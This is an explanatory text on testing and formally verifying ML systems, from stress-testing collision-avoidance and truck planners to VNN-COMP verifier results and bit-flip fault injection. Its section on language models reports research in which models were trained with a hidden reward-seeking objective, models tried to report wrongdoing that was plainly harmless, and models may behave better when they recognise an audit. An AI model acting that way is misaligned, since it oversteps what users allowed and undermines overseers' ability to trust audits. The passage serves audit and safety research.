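Slice discovery can only find failures that appear in the data it analyses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a failure mode may stay hidden if the test set contains few examples of it. If only 2 of the 10,000 pedestrians had had umbrellas, rather than 50, the shuttle team would probably have found nothing.

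### Searching for the events that lead to a failure

A simulator lets testers try situations that no camera has recorded. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish two kinds of search for failures. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. Let f(x) be the course of events that results, and ψ the set of all courses of events that satisfy the safety property. Falsification looks for any x that breaks the property:

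find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely-failure search also needs a probability model p(x) of the disturbances. It looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure:

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

The probability of a failure matters because testers can almost always arrange one. If a pedestrian leaps out from behind a van two metres ahead of the shuttle, no detector can prevent the collision. Developers learn more from a collision that requires only ordinary noise and a pedestrian walking normally.

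Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. Applied to the shuttle, their loop would run like this:

1. The simulator puts the shuttle and a pedestrian in their starting positions.
2. A learning program, the adversary, chooses a disturbance for the next time step, such as a change in the pedestrian's walking speed.
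3. The shuttle's software reacts, the simulator advances by one step, and the adversary receives a reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the shuttle hits the pedestrian or time runs out.
5. The adversary adjusts its choices to collect more reward, and the simulator starts again.

After a set number of runs, the testers examine the one with the highest total reward. The reward depends on the stage of the run:

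| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| During the run | log p(x given s), the log-probability of the disturbance x in the current state s |
| End of a run with a failure | A fixed bonus R |
| End of a run without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |

The miss distance lets the adversary improve before it has caused any collisions, because a near miss scores higher than a run in which the pedestrian was never in danger. The log-probabilities favour likely failures, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, a collision that needs three disturbances of probability 0.1 each (product 0.001) scores slightly higher than one that needs a disturbance of probability 0.001 and two of probability 0.9 (product 0.00081). The bonus has to be large enough that any collision scores higher than any near miss.

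Lee and colleagues used a search to find failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found 18 failures in 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and 25 in 100 encounters between three. Random simulation with the same computing time as the two-aircraft search found none. In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction, so a pilot told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft.

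Adaptive stress testing also works on a commercial product. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a driverless truck's planning software in a simulated highway manoeuvre where another vehicle moves into the truck's lane. The only disturbance allowed was noise in the other vehicle's perceived position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs.

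Those collisions followed a similar pattern, which makes the success rate less impressive. Warner and colleagues also tried a generative model, repeatedly retraining it on the noise sequences that came closest to a collision. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more probable under the noise model. Adaptive stress testing aims for the most likely failure, but the learning program can settle on a less likely one. Nine varied collisions are probably more useful than hundreds of nearly identical ones for finding unlisted faults.

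Four of the nine were beyond the truck's braking ability, but the planner could have avoided the other five. The study did not compare the simulation with reality, so whether any of these failures would occur on a real road is unknown. Torc Robotics, whose employees are among the authors, funded the work.

### Testing without a correct answer

Image tests usually need a person to mark every pedestrian. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking a relation between the outputs for two inputs. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) uses two relations for systems that detect objects on the road. If the tester inserts an object into a scene, the system should report that object and otherwise give the same output. If the tester deletes an object, only that object should disappear from the output. The tester knows what changed, so nobody has to label the rest of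 the scene.

Other relations concern the weather or the rules of the road. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites an early example, DeepRoad, which changes the surroundings in a driving scene and looks for inconsistent driving. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules, and three experts then judged whether each relation matched its rule. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that Lindvall and colleagues found collisions and perception failures by varying the geometry and environment of simulated drone flights.

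A metamorphic test can't catch an error that is the same before and after the input is changed. If the detector misses a woman in the original image and also in a slightly darker copy, the outputs agree and the detector passes. The relation can also be wrong. If the tester darkens the image until nobody could see her, a missed detection is no longer evidence of a fault in the model. Someone also has to think of the relation. If the shuttle team had thought of umbrellas, it could digitally add them to people whom the detector finds easily and count how many detections vanish.

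### Do the tests exercise the model enough?

In conventional software, testers measure coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never execute. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore* with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If 920 of 1,000 neurons do so, coverage is 92 percent, and the tester looks for inputs that activate the other 80.

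The analogy is weak, because a line of code often has an identifiable job and a neuron usually doesn't. The same neurons may be active when the detector finds a pedestrian and when it misses one. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test sets designed to increase coverage. Test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, and their inputs were less natural. The defects in that study were successful adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to make the network err, so the result might not hold for every kind of fault. It is still a good reason not to treat high coverage as evidence of thorough testing.

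Mutation testing measures the tests more directly. The tester damages the system in many small ways and counts how many of the damaged versions, called mutants, the tests can tell from the original. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) is a tool that does this for deep-learning systems, using 24 kinds of damage based on real faults, such as wrong labels or missing training data. Because two training runs differ by chance even without damage, the tester has to train several copies of each version and compare them statistically.

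The shuttle team could create a mutant by removing every umbrella from the training data. Suppose the detector then misses 45 of the 50 umbrella holders in the test set instead of 30. Overall misses rise from 100 to 115 in 10,000, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. The overall score would therefore not expose the mutant, and the team would learn that its test set has too few umbrellas to reveal a shortage of them in training. However, each mutant requires retraining, and the results don't show whether the test set would reveal faults unlike the mutants.

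### Red-teaming and automated audits of language models

A language model's input is a whole conversation, and testers can rarely measure how close a conversation came to causing a failure, which would help guide their search. They have relied heavily on red-teaming, in which people play difficult or malicious users and try to get the model to do something it should not. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 such attempts from paid participants. When several people reviewed the same attempts, they often disagreed about which had succeeded, so human judgement is a rather uncertain standard for measuring anything else.

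Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault for them to find, much as in mutation testing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the program that graded its answers during training, even where the program's scoring was mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model as an ordinary customer would, did not.

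In automated audits, language models do the investigating. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers at the AI developer Anthropic set an agent to look for the same hidden objective. It succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when another program pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. So a single automated audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no such objective, at least with the agents of that time.

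Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool for broader searches. A person describes a situation, and one model writes the user's messages and invents the results of any tools the model under test calls. A judge model then scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception, so that people can read the worst cases first. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 of these descriptions. Some of them tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as a company releasing clean water into the ocean. Few people would have listed this failure, but the search could find it only because someone had written scenarios about corporate misconduct.

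The judge also makes mistakes. For *Bloom* (2025), a related tool, Anthropic compared the scores of 11 judge models with human scores for 40 conversations. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same ranking. That is good enough for deciding which conversations to read first, but it isn't an error rate, and 40 conversations are too few to show how well a judge scores rare behaviour.

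Even a low error rate causes trouble when the behaviour is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 conversations contain a real violation. A judge that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces about 109 flags, of which only 9 are real. People can sort these out by reading 109 conversations. Finding the tenth violation is harder, because it sits among almost 9,900 conversations that nobody plans to read. A random sample of unflagged conversations would give some idea of how much the judge misses, though at this rate the sample would have to be large. (A model that recognises an audit as a test may also behave better than usual, which no judge can correct.)

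### From a single failure to a repair

Before developers can decide what to repair after a collision or a bad conversation, they need to know whether other failures share its cause. Lee and colleagues grouped their near-collisions by hand. Warner and colleagues used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to reduce each noise sequence to a few numbers, then sorted the sequences into three groups. They reconstructed a typical sequence for each group and replayed it, which led to a collision in every scenario they tried. Such a sequence is useful for retesting because it represents its group better than any single accident does.

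Failures that share a pattern may still have several possible causes. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best detectors it examined missed children more often than adults, and it offered several explanations. Children may be rare in the data, partly because they are at school during working hours. They also look smaller in the images and move in more varied ways. More pictures of children would help if they are rare in the data, but if size is the main cause, the builders may need a higher-resolution camera.

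The shuttle team might guess that its detector misses people with umbrellas because the umbrella hides their head and shoulders. But Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detection models and found that hiding the joints of the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. To test its guess, the team could cover the same part of each person with a plain grey patch instead of an umbrella. If the detector then finds most of them, the umbrellas themselves are probably causing the misses, and training on more images of umbrellas is a sensible repair.

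The cause of a failure is easier to see in models that first predict features people can name and then derive the answer from those features. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies such models. In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, it misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so developers would need more varied examples of the digit 3. In another group, it recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. Nearly all such pairs in the training data were red, and the errors came from the few that were not, so developers would need more pairs of 1s in other colours. The method requires labels for all the relevant features, which few teams have.

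A targeted repair can achieve more than general retraining. Zhang and colleagues found that a detector did badly on bicycles partly hidden by a person. Retraining on all the bicycle images raised its average precision (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms) for bicycles from 27.20 to 28.58. Giving extra weight to images that resembled the failures raised it to 33.59.

After a repair, the team should test with new examples of the failure. The shuttle team chose its repair by studying the 50 umbrella holders, so a good result on those 50 could be misleading. The team also has to look for new failures elsewhere. Lee and colleagues adapted adaptive stress testing to do this by running two systems side by side and rewarding the adversary when one failed and the other did not. They compared a prototype of ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. Across 2,700 starting situations,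 they found 10 in which ACAS X could fail while TCAS did not, and 22 in which the reverse was true. ACAS X was safer overall, but the overall improvement alone would not have revealed those 10 situations.

### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They say that in each case, either no near-collision was reachable from the starting position or the search missed it.

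A search also gives little information about how often a system fails, because the adversary chooses disturbances to cause harm. In the same manoeuvre, one search made the truck collide in 94.6 percent of runs and the other in about 3 percent, and neither figure is the truck's chance of crashing. The collision rate also depends on the search's settings. When Warner and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which controls how strongly the adversary adjusts after each run, the share of runs with collisions fell from 96 percent to 3 percent. A tester who had picked the wrong learning rate could have concluded that the truck was safe when the search was badly tuned.

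*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that a vehicle's success in the hardest scenarios generally does not show that it is safe in easier ones. That inference is common in hardware testing, but all eight autopilots the paper examined lacked the properties needed to make it valid.

According to an overview by the Stanford AI Lab, it remains an open question how confident engineers can be when a search finds no failures. Engineers need a proof to rule failures out, and they need trials that follow a known probability distribution to estimate how often failures occur. The 2,000 random runs of the truck followed such a distribution and had no collisions, so they put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for that manoeuvre and under the assumed noise.

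## What can formal verification prove about a neural network?

A search can miss a failure, but a proof covers every input in a chosen set, including inputs that nobody would think to test. Formal verification uses mathematics to produce such proofs. For a network f, a set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs, the claim to prove is:

for every x in X, f(x) is in S

A single counterexample, an x in X whose output lies outside S, refutes the claim. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and S might contain every output that ranks the correct label first. There are too many such images to run through the network one at a time, so the verification tool, or verifier, has to analyze the whole set at once.

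A verifier is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" even when the claim is true. That answer is harmless, but a false proof from an unsound verifier may lead engineers to stop looking for a failure that exists.

### A proof by hand

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs:

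y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, this doesn't prove the claim, but it doesn't refute it either. The calculation ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x, and y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

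Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem:

| Case | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| x between −1 and 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases y is at most 1, and the two cases cover every allowed input, so the claim is true.

Carrying ranges through the layers is the simplest form of bound propagation. Dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one is branch-and-bound.

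### How current tools combine the two

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Instead of a range, a verifier can give each ReLU an upper and a lower straight line. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In the small network l is −1 and u is 1, which gives:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, so this proves the claim without any splitting. The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) is never less than αz, but some slopes give tighter bounds than others. Equal slopes for the two ReLUs prove that y ≥ 0, while a slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second proves only that y ≥ x, which leaves open that y is as low as −1.

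In a deep network the gaps between the lines and the true function add up from layer to layer, and the verifier usually has to split as well. A typical tool works like this:

1. It searches for a counterexample, and stops if it finds one.
2. It computes bounds for the whole input set, and reports a proof if they lie within the safe set.
3. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating one ReLU as active (z ≥ 0) in one half and inactive (z ≤ 0) in the other.
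4. It bounds each half, discards any half that it has proved safe, and splits the rest again.
5. It reports a proof when no parts are left, a counterexample if it finds one, or "unknown" if time runs out.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes α, and makes the bounds account for the splits by adjusting a second set of numbers, β. It runs these calculations on graphics processors.

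Results from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, give an idea of how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searched for counterexamples and propagated bounds but never split. SuperSimple proved 544 claims, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Both compute their bounds with the same software library, so most of the difference probably comes from splitting and the refinements that support it. SuperSimple came much closer to α,β-CROWN at refuting claims, with 1,007 refutations against 1,182.

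### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified an early prototype in which 45 neural networks chose the advisory. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and an intruder. Its five outputs are the possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn.

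Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units because the number of cases grows so quickly. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so 300 of them give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Their tool, Reluplex, first solves the linear equations that connect the layers and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to disagree with its input. It then repairs the disagreements one by one, and splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases only when repairs are not enough. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), a method for checking robustness that used Reluplex, ReLUs cause most of the difficulty, and this approach often lets the solver ignore many of them.

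Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not change the advice. Such a proof covers a continuous range of encounters, which no number of simulated flights could do.

The networks later became a standard test for verifiers. The test has 186 claims to check, because four of its ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six each apply to just one. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 139 of the claims and refuted the other 47. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each claim.

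Each of the 47 refutations means that at least one encounter within the stated range violates the property. That encounter may be common or almost never occur, and verification does not measure how often it occurs. The refutations therefore do not mean that a quarter of the system's advice was wrong.

### What the competitions show

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its claims. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or refutation and loses 150 for an incorrect result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition.

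| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 8, of which 1 withdrew | 11 |
| Benchmarks | 16 regular, 9 extended | 24 regular, 6 extended |
| Claims in the regular benchmarks | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Most claims solved | α,β-CROWN: 2,575 (95 percent) | α,β-CROWN: 3,164 (94 percent) |
| Second most | NeuralSAT: 2,437 (90 percent) | Vibecheck: 3,108 (92 percent) |
| Third most | PyRAT: 2,092 (78 percent) | PyRAT: 2,679 (79 percent) |

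These percentages are a poor guide to results on an arbitrary network. The participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which to include, and some benchmarks leave out claims that are too easy. One text-classification benchmark accounts for 1,080 of the claims in each year, and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters. The two years also used different sets of claims, so the fall from 95 to 94 percent does not mean the tools got worse.

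The largest network in either year was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, which concern changes to between one pixel and the whole image. It proved only 123 of the 200 claims about two much smaller vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models. Each had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

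The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If the input set is small enough, most ReLUs are either active for every input in it or inactive for every input, so the verifier has few cases to check even in a huge network. A small network can be harder to verify if its input set is large or its nonlinear functions are difficult to enclose between straight lines.

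### Verifiers can be wrong

A verifier that uses a sound method can still report false proofs if its implementation has errors. To look for such proofs, the α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, a benchmark of claims with counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. In 2025, all 50 of its claims were false, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and another tool, CORA, reported proofs for 18. Both tools received points for these answers under the rule that determined the official ranking.

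In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for a tool called nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. An early version of another tool, Agate, had 955. Its developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and mark a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims about the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's builders had removed the claims for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that answered "proved" every time could have received full marks. The builders warn that the remaining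 claims may not expose an unsound verifier.

The same caution applies to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second in the 2026 competition with no incorrect results, but an engineer who wanted to use its proofs in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, would still want an independent check. Researchers are working on verifiers that write out each proof so that a separate program can check it, and Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require this in the competition.

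### Is the guarantee worth having?

The National Academies accept that formal methods can certify a network against some kinds of altered input, such as images whose pixels change by less than a set amount. But they call these kinds "highly restrictive" and add that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks. In their view, engineers have to rely on testing instead.

The results on VGG16 weaken the objection about scale only slightly, because 18 claims about small changes to particular images don't show whether the classifier works. The objection about restrictiveness seems stronger. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves slightly while a network identifies objects in a room. This kind of change is realistic, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 claims in 2026. But the camera turns by only a few ten-thousandths of a degree or moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the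 shuttle, at 8 metres a second, covers in just over a millionth of a second.

Larger changes are harder to certify. Ladner and colleagues report on classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One of them labels 85 percent of small, unaltered test photographs correctly. For 60 percent, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label stays correct if each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its full range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labels 58 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent. A builder who wants a guarantee against larger changes may have to accept a much less accurate model.

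Verifiers are also useful for finding faults. Three traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition had test accuracies between 82 and 96 percent on German signs. No tool proved any of the 45 claims about how the networks respond to altered images, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36. A developer could learn as much from a search that finds failures. A verifier adds something when it proves that no counterexample exists, because the developer then knows that further searching within that set of inputs is pointless.

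The National Academies' objection that input sets are restrictive applies less to control networks. Such a network often has fewer than ten inputs, each with a physical meaning such as speed or distance, so the input set can cover every situation that the designers care about. If the shuttle's builders replaced its braking program with a small network, they could try to prove that it brakes at every combination of speed and distance that requires braking.

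### Proofs over a control loop

Proving that a controller gives the right command in each situation does not prove that the vehicle stays safe, because each command changes the vehicle's state, the new state produces another command, and small errors may accumulate. Reachability analysis follows this loop. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands the network could give in them. It then uses the vehicle's equations of motion to bound the next states, and repeats the process for as many steps as necessary. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for that period.

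Suppose a learned controller keeps the shuttle near the middle of its lane. At each step it reads the offset x from the centre, in metres, and moves the shuttle back by half that amount, so the next offset is x − 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the next offset lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the correction depends on the offset, so it subtracts a number between −0.5 and 0.5 from a number between −1 and 1 and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After another step the range is −2.25 to 2.25. The calculated range keeps growing even though the shuttle is settling in the middle of its lane. CORA and similar tools avoid much of this growth by using sets that record how quantities vary together, which is also why the straight lines worked better than ranges in the small network.

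The example also allows a shorter proof. Every offset between −1 and 1 leads to another offset in that range, so a shuttle that starts there never leaves. Engineers call such a range forward invariant, and proving this property for a single step proves it for any length of time.

The competition includes several problems of this kind. In one benchmark, a second network defines a set of states for a control task, and the verifier tries to prove that every state in the set meets the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the set. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. In another benchmark, the verifier checks whether a learned controller keeps a small drone stable. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 instances and refuted the other 12. Controllers with such proofs are attractive as backups for less predictable ones.

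These results apply to a mathematical model of the machine. In the drone benchmark, the equations of motion are a small neural network trained to approximate a drone that moves in two dimensions. If the real drone behaves differently, for example in a gust of wind, the proof may not apply. Engineers can allow for such differences, but they have to measure or assume how large the differences are.

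### Why "there is a pedestrian" resists proof

The important claim to prove about the shuttle's detector is that it reports a pedestrian whenever one is in the path. The proof would require defining X as the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write that set down in terms of pixels, and if they could, the shuttle could use the definition as its detector. The National Academies raise the same difficulty about defining the set of images that contain a car.

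The usual workaround is to start from an image that a person has labelled. One benchmark uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, with images only 52 pixels wide. Each of its 72 claims is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any small change to the pixels. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of them. But a proof about a photograph of a woman without an umbrella does not extend to the same woman with one, because the umbrella changes many pixels by a large amount. The builders would need proofs for photographs of every relevant kind of pedestrian, so they would again depend on an incomplete collection of examples.

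Another approach uses a second network, a generator, to produce the images. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. X can therefore cover changes that are meaningful to a driver. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, which excludes fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

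Proofs about text classifiers have a similar problem. For the text-classification benchmark, researchers took sentences that a safety filter should recognise, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. They wrote variants of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing the results. The verifier checked whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these claims and refuted 662. The proofs cover the small classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

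Some useful properties can be stated without defining what an image or sentence means. A new version of the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several runs of one network in a single claim. Engineers could use it to state that, all else equal, a braking network never brakes less hard when the pedestrian is closer. A violation would clearly be a fault, though proving the property would not guarantee that the network brakes hard enough.

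### Real numbers and rounded ones

Many verification algorithms treat the network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. A computer rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because that format cannot represent 100,000,001 exactly. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same weighted inputs in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the same network.

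Kaulen and colleagues encountered this in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. One tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of 200 claims about image classifiers. It ranked first on that benchmark when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, but last when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, which made 19 of those proofs count as wrong.

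For 2026, the organisers fixed the software that runs the networks and required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input set. If the network's output for a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still receives full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the results reproducible but do not determine the correct answer in borderline cases.

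Engineers can deal with rounding in two ways. They can choose a verifier that accounts for it, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does on ordinary processors, though the vehicle's own computer may still round differently. Or they can prove a stricter limit than they need. The output of the small network above had to stay below 1.5, and the proof showed that it stays at or below 1, so rounding errors of a few millionths would not break the requirement. This second approach works only if the engineers know how large the errors can become on the vehicle's processor. If they later convert the weights to a lower precision to make the network run faster, they need a new proof because the network has changed.

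## If a fault is present, how often does it become a failure?

A proof about a network assumes that the computer carries out the network's calculations correctly, but hardware can fail. Radiation can flip a stored bit, and a worn or badly made chip can return wrong results for months. Many of these faults do no harm. Engineers use fault injection to find out how many do, causing faults on purpose and counting how many lead to a failure. This gives the conditional probability of a failure given that a fault is present.

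### Running an injection campaign

A campaign repeats four steps:

1. Choose a fault model, a description of the faults to imitate, such as "one bit of one weight flips and stays wrong until the computer restarts".
2. Place the fault at random, or in a particular part of the system if the aim is to compare parts.
3. Run the system on a realistic workload, once with the fault and once without it.
4. Compare the two runs and class the result as masked, detected, silently wrong or crashed.

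A masked fault leaves the output unchanged. Silent data corruption is a wrong result that comes with no warning, which is why engineers usually fear it most.

Suppose the shuttle's builders apply this fault model to their detector. In each simulated run, they flip one bit, then let the shuttle approach its next pedestrian. The numbers are illustrative.

| Result | Runs | Runs in which the shuttle did not stop in time |
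|---|---|---|
| Masked: the detector's reports stay the same | 9,000 | 0 |
| Detected: a check notices the damage and reloads the weights | 400 | 10 |
| Silently wrong: the reports change without warning | 450 | 150 |
| Crashed: the detector stops running | 150 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 |

A silent error doesn't always make the shuttle fail, while a detected fault can do so if reloading the weights takes too long.

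The estimated probability of failure given a fault is p = 200/10,000, or 2 percent. With n = 10,000 runs, the usual 95 percent interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.02 ± 0.0027

About 1.7 to 2.3 percent of these faults become failures. If the memory has 1,000 such faults per billion hours, the expected number of failures in that time is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20.

This multiplication is valid only if the raw rate counts the same faults as the campaign. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated faults in a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models. To save time, they first removed faults that the test program could not activate, which cut the candidate fault locations for one program from 6,925 to 1,507. For that program, multiplying the share of failures among the remaining faults by the raw rate of all faults would overstate the failure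 rate more than fourfold.

The injected faults must also occur in the same places as real ones, in the same proportions, and real faults must be rare enough to arrive one at a time. A flipped weight is still wrong when the next pedestrian comes along, but some faults spoil only a single calculation and can cause a failure only if they occur during an approach. If each of the shuttle's 10 approaches an hour lasts five seconds, the shuttle is approaching someone 1.4 percent of the time. Even if 2 percent of momentary faults during an approach caused a failure, 1,000 momentary faults per billion hours would cause only about 0.3 failures. The interval of 1.7 to 2.3 percent covers none of these problems, because it allows only for chance in which faults the builders drew.

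### Why some bits matter more than others

A 32-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation in powers of two. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent, and 23 bits, the mantissa, give the digits. The computer stores 0.2 as approximately:

1.6 × 2^(124 − 127)

Here 124 is the stored exponent and 127 is a fixed offset. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the number by about 0.000000015, but flipping the first exponent bit has a much larger effect. It turns 124 (01111100 in binary) into 252 (11111100), and the number becomes 1.6 × 2^125, about 6.8 × 10^37. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, recorded this jump when they flipped one bit during a language model's calculations. The huge value spread through later steps and changed the output.

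A flip in the exponent can also shrink a number. For finite values, flipping exponent bit j, counted from 0 at the low end, multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1 (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*). Any number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit. Most values inside a network are small, so flipping that bit usually makes them enormous.

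Chai and colleagues tested how often a flipped bit silently changes a model's output by injecting 500 flips at each of several bit positions. Flipping the top exponent bit changed the output in up to 24.2 percent of runs, while flipping a low mantissa bit did so in less than 1 percent on every model.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

For *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), Huang, Di and Li built LLMFI, a tool that flips bits while a language model is answering. They tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks. In each trial they flipped one bit, either in a stored weight or in an activation (an intermediate result). Averaged across the models, accuracy fell by up to about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and up to about 5 on tasks that required longer answers.

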